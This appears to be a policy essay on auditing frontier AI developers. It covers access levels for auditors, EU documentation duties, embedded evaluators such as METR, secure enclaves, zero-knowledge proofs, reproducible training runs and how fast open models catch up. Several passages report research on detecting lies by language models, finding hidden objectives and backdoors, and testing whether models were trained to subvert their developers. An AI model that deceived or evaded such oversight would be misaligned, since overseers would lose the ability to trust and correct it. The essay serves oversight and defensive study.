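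*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it lets auditors test the actual system and repeat the test easily without having to understand the model's design. Cen and Alur add that, leaving resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to reproduce the system from scratch. An auditor should therefore have a reason for each further level of access.

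### What deeper access adds

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure how much those further steps help. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as automated auditors, and varied each probe's size, number of queries and access to a model's internals. The benefit depended heavily on the task.

In the first task, the probes estimated, for each of 1,650 small classifiers, how far its average predictions differed between two groups of people. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, while access to the internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising, since an auditor can calculate the gap between the groups from enough outputs.

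In the second, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent, and the probes were used to detect the substitution. Goyal and colleagues scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probes with access only to the model's final prediction stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. Full access to the internals raised the score by about 0.19 on average, but detection was still far from reliable.

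The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Here a little access went a long way:

| What the probe could use | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |

Each further layer added 0.01 or less. With only the text of the replies, the probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, so a regulator that based an access rule on one model could get it wrong for another. The probes were also much worse at detecting kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds of lies more access made the result worse.

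These results support giving auditors some access to internals, particularly where a developer might tamper with the evidence, but they don't support a rule that more access is always better. They also provide almost no evidence on whether auditors need training details, because Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to training data or documents. In a more relevant earlier experiment that they cite, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and the training data succeeded, and a team that could only query the model failed. Since the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result alone doesn't show how much the data contributed.

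### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Usual length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with the chain of thought and the option of switching off filters; the company's formal statements about training | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed training runs; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
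| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; parts of the training data; records of computing use; interviews with staff | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
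| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Auditors use information about training at every level, but they can check more of it at higher levels. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts the company's account. At AAL-2, the auditor compares that account with samples, reproduces some of the company's tests and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. The auditor does not have enough access to rule out most forms of concealment until AAL-3.

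Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year if companies invested in protecting their intellectual property during audits. They thought AAL-3 would be very difficult and AAL-4 was not yet feasible.

They also want auditors to examine whole companies, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the company's overall risk. An auditor might find that a company controls its public chatbot well but never look at an internal model with wider permissions. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose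 much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was seeking a role as an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company with access to its private material. But the problem's early origin is a good reason to examine more than the model a company plans to release.

### Confidential documentation in the European Union

European law already gives a regulator the right to see much of this information. Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists what the developer of a general-purpose model must document, including the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimise. It also covers where the training data came from, how the developer selected and cleaned it, and how much computing power the training used.

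The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's cutoff. Developers of models with systemic risk must also document their evaluations, their adversarial testing and any changes such as alignment training and fine-tuning. They must keep the documentation up to date and, on request, give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The public receives only a summary of the training content.

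Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code in the file, request only the information that is strictly necessary, keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. The duty of confidentiality also applies to outside experts who help to apply the Act.

The documents may contain less of the recipe than Annex XI suggests. The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments from July 2025 that developers can use to show compliance, includes a Model Documentation Form. The form indicates whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build products on the model. For the training process, developers give a general description of the main stages and choices, with a suggested length of a few hundred words. An official could learn from this that a developer used human ratings to train a model, and why, but probably not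 enough to repeat the training.

The Code's safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk and requires a fuller document, the model report. In it, the developer describes the model, its development, the evaluations and the safeguards, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. The developer publishes a summarised version where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave sensitive commercial information out of it. This is very close to what supporters of confidential access want.

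The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. When it formally requests information, it must state the legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. A developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and can demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code. The Commission can therefore learn more than the short form contains, but how much more will depend on whether its officials know what to ask.

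Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, whereas California's SB 53 only requires a large developer to explain how it uses outside assessors. An annual audit makes a developer open its records to an outsider even when no official suspects a problem. But the value of the Illinois audits will depend on how much the auditors can see, since an auditor working at AAL-1 would still take the developer's word for most of what happened in training.

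### METR inside the companies

No law required the best-known trial of confidential access across several companies. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR assessed the risk of people losing control of AI agents at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to its legal advisers, Neal & Leroy (2026), METR had technical access to each company's models and reviewed non-public information about their capabilities, alignment and control measures.

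The companies also told METR how they used AI agents internally, which outsiders can hardly find out any other way. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that METR combined this information with public evidence, six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. In one benchmark, agents had to recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, and they could complete some tasks that would take a person weeks.

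METR prepared a private report for each company and a single public report. This let it discuss each company's weaknesses with the people who could fix them, while the public got an assessment of the industry. However, readers of the public report have less information for judging any one company.

In October 2026 METR set out terms for outsiders with access comparable to an employee's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish without long delays, and be open about redactions and limits on access. A day later Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to what its own risk assessment teams have.

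Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits to METR's staff, even inside Anthropic's offices. Yet architecture is one of the first items in Annex XI, so a European official can demand a description of it, though the official may get only a general one. Anthropic presumably thinks METR can judge most risks without knowing the architecture. If that is right, even close oversight may not need the whole recipe.

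Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, under the lowest of three access tiers that Anthropic is developing. That may be enough for a narrow question. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI also began pilots with four outside assessors in November. In one pilot, Apollo Research will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, the first of four claims in its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026).

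### Objections and replies

Developers worry most about leaks, because they cannot take back a recipe once a rival has it. Every additional reader could talk carelessly or fall for a phishing email. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. An auditor who works for several developers might also carry ideas between them without meaning to.

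Casper and colleagues reply that developers already run a similar or perhaps greater risk with their employees, because AI companies regularly recruit from each other. Auditors can sign the same confidentiality agreements as employees, and financial auditors face further legal duties. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Companies could also use clean teams, small vetted groups whose members are barred from moving into roles where they could exploit what they learn.

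These precautions are less effective against a hostile state, and a regulator that held detailed files from every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies. The EU reduces this danger by leaving most documentation with the developer until an official requests it. Having evaluators work on the developer's own hardware also reduces it.

An auditor may also go easy on a company that pays it or controls its access, a problem known as capture. When Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. It also cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

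Capture can affect black-box testing too, but deep access probably makes it worse. An evaluator who has spent months learning a company's systems has more to lose if the company ends the arrangement. Brundage and colleagues suggest mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. At AAL-3 and above, they suggest that someone other than the audited company pay for the audit. A legal duty to undergo audits would also help, since a company could not respond to criticism by ending them. It could still look for a more lenient auditor unless someone else chose the auditor.

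A regulator may also receive an excellent file and fail to understand it. This is a serious problem for a small agency, and more documents won't solve it. The Commission can appoint outside experts, and Illinois will leave the technical work to auditors, but these experts are scarce too. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some problems unexamined. He would still rather have six evaluators than none, and thinks Anthropic should add more as its models become more capable.

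Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions. Access to the training recipe is useful only if evaluators have time to study it and the company has to respond to what they find.

The direct cost is a weaker objection. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost a company just above California's $500 million revenue threshold 0.2% of its annual revenue, and the leading developers a far smaller share. Delay could be more expensive. The researchers who know the training process best would have to answer the auditors' questions, possibly while a finished model waited for release. Evaluators who follow a model throughout its development could ask many of those questions earlier, but they would be a permanent expense.

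A more basic objection is that AI auditors have no settled standards to audit against. An accountant can give a brief public opinion because investors know roughly what the accountant checked and what counts as a pass. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nothing similar exists for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. She argues that people cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement, and that the evidence should therefore be public.

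Supporters of confidential access could answer that most of the evidence can be public even if the recipe is not. An auditor could publish the test methods, results and reasoning, and state which conclusions depend on private material. That would work well where the private material only confirms a point that readers can already assess, but it works badly where most of the argument depends on that material, as in METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic.

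## The view that overseers can receive verified answers without the underlying data

An auditor who wants one fact from a developer's training records usually has to read many others to find it, and could later repeat any of them. Supporters of a more technical approach would leave the records with the developer. The auditor would submit a question, and a computer that neither side can tamper with would run it on the records and release only the answer, with evidence that it is correct.

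Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, call this aim structured transparency. A system achieves it to the extent that it enforces preset rules about who may learn what, when, and how they may use it. The aim long predates computers. A secret ballot gives the public an exact count without revealing how anyone voted, and a sniffer dog can clear a suitcase without anyone opening it.

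The main advantage is that a leaked answer does far less damage than a leaked file. A developer could therefore answer questions from overseers it would never allow into its offices, such as a foreign government's agency. It could also give the public stronger evidence than an auditor's word. For example, a verified "yes" would show that a model is above California's threshold of 10^26 operations without revealing whether the figure was 2 × 10^26 or 50 × 10^26.

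### The five parts

Trask and colleagues describe three problems with ordinary disclosure. The copy problem is that anyone who receives a document can pass it on. The bundling problem is that the useful fact comes attached to others, as when a doorman checking a customer's age also sees the address on the driving licence. A trusted inspector can help with both, but the inspector becomes another party who could misuse the information, which is the recursive oversight problem. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, add the edit problem, in which an owner can alter information before handing it over and the recipient cannot tell.

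Structured transparency has five parts, which Trask and colleagues compare to the precautions someone might take with a letter.

| Part | What it guarantees | In a letter | A technique that supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Someone can process information without being able to read it | The envelope | Secure enclaves |
| Output privacy | The recipient cannot work back from the answer to the data | Leaving private details out | Differential privacy |
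| Input verification | The data come from the stated source | The signature | Digital signatures and hashes |
| Output verification | The computer ran the right calculation | The wax seal | Zero-knowledge proofs, or an enclave's signed certificate |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the rules without the agreement of those concerned | A safe with a combination lock | Software that needs several parties' approval |

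Privacy and verification tend to conflict. A customer could hide their address from a doorman by cutting the date of birth out of their driving licence and showing only that piece, but the doorman would not accept it. The newer tools are useful because they let someone verify one fact without seeing the rest.

### One question from start to finish

Suppose an auditor asks whether any grader read the chain of thought during a particular training run. The answer affects how far an overseer can rely on the model's written reasoning. The developer could state that no grader did, but to prove it by ordinary means, the developer would have to show the auditor its training logs, which also record the tasks, rewards and grader design.

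During training, each time the training program calls a grader, it records the exact text it sent. Every day the developer puts the log through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing one character produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same one. The developer signs the string and sends it to the auditor with a hash of that day's checkpoint, which ties the log to a particular run. The auditor learns nothing useful about the log from the string but can later tell whether the developer has rewritten it. This provides input verification, but a false log also has a valid hash, so the auditor has to trust that the log was complete in the first place.

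The two sides then agree on a program to search the log. To do this, they have to decide what counts as reading the chain of thought, since a grader might receive a summary of it from another model, or a simple script might deduct points for long reasoning without analysing its content. The developer can provide invented logs in the same format so that the auditor can test the program without seeing real ones. Once both sides have approved the exact code, the system should run only that code. This arrangement, called flow governance, works only if the developer doesn't withhold approval to block awkward questions.

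The program runs in a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose contents the hardware hides even from the machine's operator. The developer gets input privacy because the program can read the whole log while the auditor sees none of it. Both sides must trust the chip maker and the software that starts the enclave. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a prototype for running safety tests in enclaves, lists several known kinds of attack. In a side-channel attack, for example, the attacker infers secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes. A developer that keeps the machine in its own data centre has more opportunity to try this than an outsider.

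Only an answer in the agreed form leaves the enclave, which provides output privacy. A single yes or no reveals little, but 20 of them can distinguish between about a million (2^20) possibilities. An auditor could find a secret learning rate by asking whether it was above some value and halving the range with each question. Somebody therefore has to limit the number of questions and consider what the answers reveal together.

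For averages and totals, differential privacy sets a more exact limit. It adds enough random noise that the published result is almost equally likely with or without any one record. But that noise would make the answer about graders useless, because the auditor could be looking for a single record.

Finally, the enclave's chip signs a certificate containing hashes of the program and the log. Output verification means checking these hashes against the approved code and the strings that the auditor received during training. If they match, the right program ran on the right log. The auditor still has to trust that the chip maker has kept its signing keys secret and that the program has no bugs.

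A "no" therefore means that the agreed program found no such grader in the log the developer had committed to. A developer that ran a secret grader outside its logging system would get the same answer, so the process still depends partly on ordinary investigation. The auditor could look for gaps by comparing the log with the computing time used in the run, and an employee who knew about the grader could report it.

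### Secure enclaves

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for this purpose, has tried parts of the process with real companies. Beers and Toner (2025) describe two trials in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. In one, the French video platform Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server in 2023 and gave outside researchers mock data to work with. The researchers wrote code to test whether the platform's algorithm favoured highly suggestive videos. Dailymotion approved the code, and the researchers learned that the algorithm did not favour such videos, without seeing the real data. This also spared both sides an extensive legal review.

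The other trial, which OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes as small-scale, used enclaves on Nvidia H100 chips to protect both sides' secrets. Anthropic supplied a model, and the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) supplied biology questions. Anthropic could see the code that fed the questions to the model but not the questions. The enclave certified that it had run only code both sides had approved, and the evaluation took under two hours once everything was set up. However, the model was GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and the questions were also public, so a leak would have done no harm.

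Beers and Toner concluded that companies could no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access to outside researchers. That conclusion seems premature for frontier models, given the evidence from these trials, and they themselves expected the largest models to require significant engineering work. The enclaves that *Attestable Audits* considered could not, at the time, split a model across several GPUs, which large models require.

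OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the GPT-2 trial fell short of the main milestone, but reports a later evaluation that reached it. In a double-blind evaluation, the developer cannot see the test and the tester cannot see the model. OpenMined is reporting on its own software, but if the account is accurate, the size of frontier models is no longer the main obstacle.

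Cost does not appear to be an obstacle either. Pour Demain, a European think tank, tested a system that lets auditors study a model's activations and gradients inside an enclave. Tinfoil (2026), the company whose enclaves were used in the test, reports an overhead of 33–38%. That is a minor expense for an audit lasting a few weeks.

These trials examined finished models or usage data, and none searched a training log. But searching a log takes much less computation than running a large model, so existing hardware should handle it. The same method could measure the overlap between training data and test questions. The developer would load its training data, and an outside tester would load secret questions. The enclave would then report how many of the questions appeared in the data, without revealing either side's material to the other.

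### Multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs

Parties who don't want to trust a chip maker can use cryptography instead. *Privacy-Preserving Data Governance* (Harvard Ash Center, 2024) explains secure multi-party computation, in which several parties jointly calculate a result while each keeps its own input private.

Adding up figures is an easy case. Suppose five companies want to know their total without revealing their individual figures. A company whose figure is 24 splits it into five random-looking numbers that add up to 24, such as 7, 31, −12, 5 and −7. It keeps one and sends one to each of the other companies, which do the same with their own figures. Each company then adds up the five numbers it holds and announces the result. The five results add up to the total, but no company can work out another's figure from the number it received.

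Training a model with multi-party computation would be far more expensive, because the parties would have to exchange messages throughout billions of calculations. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) estimates that an image-recognition network with only eight layers might require 5 petabytes of traffic and $450,000 in cloud fees if the system had to withstand cheating participants. Multi-party computation is therefore suitable for comparing a few figures between companies, but not for checking how any of them trained a frontier model.

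A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The prover expresses a calculation as a large set of equations and produces a short proof that the prover's secret numbers satisfy them. A prover making a false claim has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built an auditing system called ZkAudit on this principle. The developer publishes hashes of its data and trained weights, and a proof that training on those data produced those weights. Anyone can then propose a calculation on the data or the model, and the developer publishes the result with a proof that it is correct. Proving that a dataset of 1,020 flower photographs contained nothing similar to a copyright holder's images cost $108. Testing whether a film recommender was suppressing an item cost $0.42 to $10.59, depending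 on the precision. Testing how the recommender would have behaved under different conditions cost $8,456, because it required proving the training twice.

Those prices are low because the models and datasets were tiny. The flower audit cost about ten cents per image. At that price per item, checking a dataset of 300 million documents would cost about $30 million, and a frontier model may train on far more documents.

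The same difficulty appears in the time needed to produce a proof. The table includes figures from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

| What the developer proves | Model | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training step on one image | MobileNet v2, an image classifier | 3.5 million | Up to 328 seconds |
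| One training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| One run of the finished model | Llama-2-7B, a language model | 7 billion | 388 seconds |
| The finished model's score on a 512-token text | A language model | 13 billion | 131 seconds, estimated |

Proofs about finished models now cover models hundreds of times larger than those covered by proofs about training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is harder to prove because it is long and often random, and each step depends on the previous ones. For a network with only 10 million parameters, proving a run of 80,000 steps at 882 seconds per step would take more than two years.

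Liang and colleagues avoided this by proving how well a model performs instead of how the developer trained it. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test, so it cannot adjust the model to suit the questions. An auditor could verify a model's score on a set of refusal tests this way, for example. The 131 seconds is an estimate that Liang and colleagues made by timing the separate operations on synthetic data and adding them up. It excludes the time needed to commit to the weights, which by their figures would be about half an hour for a model of this size.

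In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still described such proofs as computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. The newer estimate suggests that they may become feasible for short tests. That would not help much with the question about graders, because two developers could produce equally good scores through very different training.

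Both ZkAudit and Liang and colleagues' method also require the auditor to know the model's architecture. Anthropic withholds that even from the METR staff who work in its offices, so it presumably would not reveal the architecture to someone checking a proof. Enclaves avoid this problem because the auditor does not need to see the code that runs the model. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits when the parties want to trust only cryptography, and enclaves when they are willing to trust hardware. For frontier models, enclaves seem the better choice for now.

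### OPEN-1B and the cost of a fully auditable run

Another way to check a training run is to repeat it. Earlier methods, proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data, test a developer's account of its training against saved checkpoints. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues point out in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that these methods provide only probabilistic evidence. The methods could miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a particular trigger, because an attacker can plant one with only a few documents.

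Repeating a training run exactly is difficult because computers round numbers. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, so two runs of the same recipe produce slightly different models. An auditor who finds a small difference can't tell whether it came from rounding or from undisclosed data.

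Gensyn, the company that trained OPEN-1B, removed this ambiguity by fixing the order of every sum, making different types of chip round in the same way, and deriving the order of the training data from a single random seed. Anyone can rerun a training step on one computer and compare the result with the published record bit for bit. The model has 1.61 billion parameters and trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps.

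Donaghy and colleagues estimate that their method takes about five times as much GPU time as optimised training. Recording a hash of the model's state at every step slowed the run by a further 22%, though they expect to eliminate most of that slowdown. The run occupied 48 H100 chips for about a month. An auditor with one such chip would need more than three and a half years to repeat it, so the team wants many volunteers to check a few steps each.

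Spot checks would catch a developer only if it cheated often. If a developer used undisclosed data in five of the steps, an auditor who reran 1,000 steps at random would have about a 6% chance of finding any of them. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would need to rerun about 45% of the steps.

OPEN-1B is fully auditable because Gensyn published its whole recipe, including the data, the code, the settings and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. A developer that wanted to keep its recipe secret could instead let an auditor pick steps at random and rerun them in an enclave. But few companies would accept a fivefold increase in the cost of their largest training run, particularly if their competitors did not have to do the same.

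OPEN-1B also covers only pretraining, whereas the question about graders and the chain of thought concerns reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the course of training depends on the model's own attempts and on how the tools and graders respond, so an exact rerun would have to reproduce those responses too.

### Adding up figures from several developers

A simpler way to hide a company's figures is to publish only industry totals. A regulator could report how much computing power developers used for training, or how often their monitors failed, without naming any of them. With multi-party computation, even the regulator would not need to see the individual figures. But a total can still reveal individual figures, particularly when few companies are included.

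US antitrust authorities faced a similar problem with hospitals, which had legitimate reasons to share statistics on prices and wages but could also use them to collude. In guidelines from the 1990s, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission described a "safety zone" in which they would not normally challenge surveys that collected these statistics. A third party had to manage the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each statistic had to include at least five contributors, with none accounting for more than 25% of it, and had to be aggregated enough that readers could not identify any contributor's figures. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in 2023, so the thresholds no longer offer legal protection, but they are still a useful starting point.

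Suppose five AI developers report their training compute and the regulator publishes only the total. The table gives two possible sets of figures, in units of 10^25 operations.

| Developer | One dominant company | Similar companies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 24 |
| B | 14 | 22 |
| C | 11 | 20 |
| D | 9 | 18 |
| E | 6 | 16 |
| Published total | 100 | 100 |

In the first case, B subtracts its own 14 and knows that the other four used 86. If B can estimate from chip purchases that C, D and E together used between 20 and 32, then A must have used between 54 and 66. B then knows its largest rival's figure to within 10%. In the second case, an equally rough estimate for C, D and E (48 to 60) puts A between 18 and 30, so B knows A's figure only to within 25%. The safety zone would have ruled out the first total, because A accounts for 60% of it, and allowed the second.

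Even the second total can reveal individual companies' figures. If four of the companies pooled their figures, they could calculate the fifth exactly. If E left the survey and the next total was 84, readers could infer that E's figure had been 16, provided the others had not changed. A total of zero would show that every company's figure was zero. California's anonymised annual report on incidents could have any of these problems.

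Adding noise works badly with so few companies. In the most common form of differential privacy, the typical error equals the largest possible individual figure divided by ε, a number that is smaller when the protection is stronger. If no company's figure could exceed 60 and ε were 1, a total of 100 would have a typical error of 60. In a survey of 1,000 companies with an average of 20 each, the same noise would change the total by only about 0.3%.

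The safety zone's age requirement also has a drawback, because older data are less useful to overseers as well as to rivals. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rose so quickly in 2026 that a figure three months out of date could have been badly misleading.

Industry-wide totals can inform the public about the industry, but they don't show which company has a problem. An overseer deciding whether a particular model is safe still needs figures from the company that developed it.

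### Who chooses the questions

The most serious limitation of structured transparency is that it answers only the questions someone asks. Suppose an auditor asks whether graders read the chain of thought in a particular training run. None did, but the developer had first trained the model on reasoning from an older model whose chain of thought graders had scored. The verified answer would be a correct "no", but the auditor might wrongly conclude that grading had not influenced the model's chain of thought, and nothing in the cryptographic proof would show that another question would have been better.

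Human investigators can face the same restriction. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. But people reading documents and talking to staff may still notice something odd and can at least report that they need to ask about it, whereas a program that searches for one type of record will ignore everything else.

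Developers also have some control over the questions. In OpenMined's deployments up to 2025, the owner of the system could refuse any question, and Beers and Toner suggest that legislation may be needed to make companies cooperate with important research. Without such a law, a developer could agree only to questions with flattering answers and then publish those answers with impressive proofs. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that their tools are morally neutral and that the people who design a system may have different ideals from the people it affects. Liang and colleagues caution that a certificate from their system is evidence about one property, not a broader guarantee of safety.

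One possible response is to put an AI auditor inside the enclave, let it read everything, and allow it to release only a short report. This would allow a more open-ended search, but a report in ordinary prose could reveal secrets. The overseer would also have to trust the AI's judgement about what mattered, which would be hard if the developer had built it.

A more practical arrangement would combine verified answers with confidential access. Evaluators working inside a company could search its records freely, identify the facts their judgement depends on, and help write precise questions about them. The company could then give verified answers to regulators in other countries, or to the public, without showing them the records. This would have helped readers of METR's redacted report on the pace of research at Anthropic. For instance, a verified statement that a redacted figure had at least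 doubled in a year would have let them check part of the argument themselves.

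## The view that training methods spread too fast to be worth hiding

Redactions, vetted auditors and secure enclaves all take money and effort, which is worth spending only if a developer's methods would otherwise stay secret. A sceptic could argue that they would not:

1. Rivals obtain frontier training methods within months, whatever auditors do.
2. An auditor who reads a recipe in confidence adds little to that flow.
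3. Hiding recipes from overseers therefore protects little, and it costs the overseers evidence they need.

Researchers have decent measurements of how quickly rivals catch up. It is harder to determine how much an auditor would speed this up, because that depends on how likely the auditor is to leak, and when.

### How far behind the followers are

Most studies compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Closed models have generally led, so the comparison shows how long open-weight models take to catch up.

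Using an index that combines scores from many tests, Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by three months on average. For January to May 2026, it put the lag at four months. To get that four-month estimate, Epoch took the best open model available on each day and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This standard is lenient, because an open model counted as level if it came out ahead in just 5% of simulated redraws of the test scores. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

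The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, giving each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and running longer attacks on simulated networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

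The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, found a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open Chinese model. It used a statistical method from school testing, which gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is then:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models from their results on 16 benchmarks and found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro matched models that were only two months old.

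The choice of test also mattered in *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, which found a much longer lag on tests with private questions. Developers of open models may be training towards the public tests, so the lag measured on those is probably too short. The lag on private tests could be somewhat too long, since testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can reduce the scores.

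| Measurement | Subject | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General index | 3 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General index | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, open models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including hacking | 8 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | Mixed | 4–6 |
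| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | Mixed | 8–10 |

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months, which falls in the same range.

Followers do catch up within months, but these figures all measure the age of closed models that open models have already matched. A developer deciding whether to disclose a new method needs to know how long rivals will take to match it, which could be much longer if the method is unusually hard to copy.

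Early reports about a new model can also exaggerate how far a follower has caught up. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled leading American models on key benchmarks. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models.

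### How quickly a capability becomes cheaper

Companies behind the frontier often have much less computing power than the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Whether such companies can catch up depends partly on how quickly better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability.

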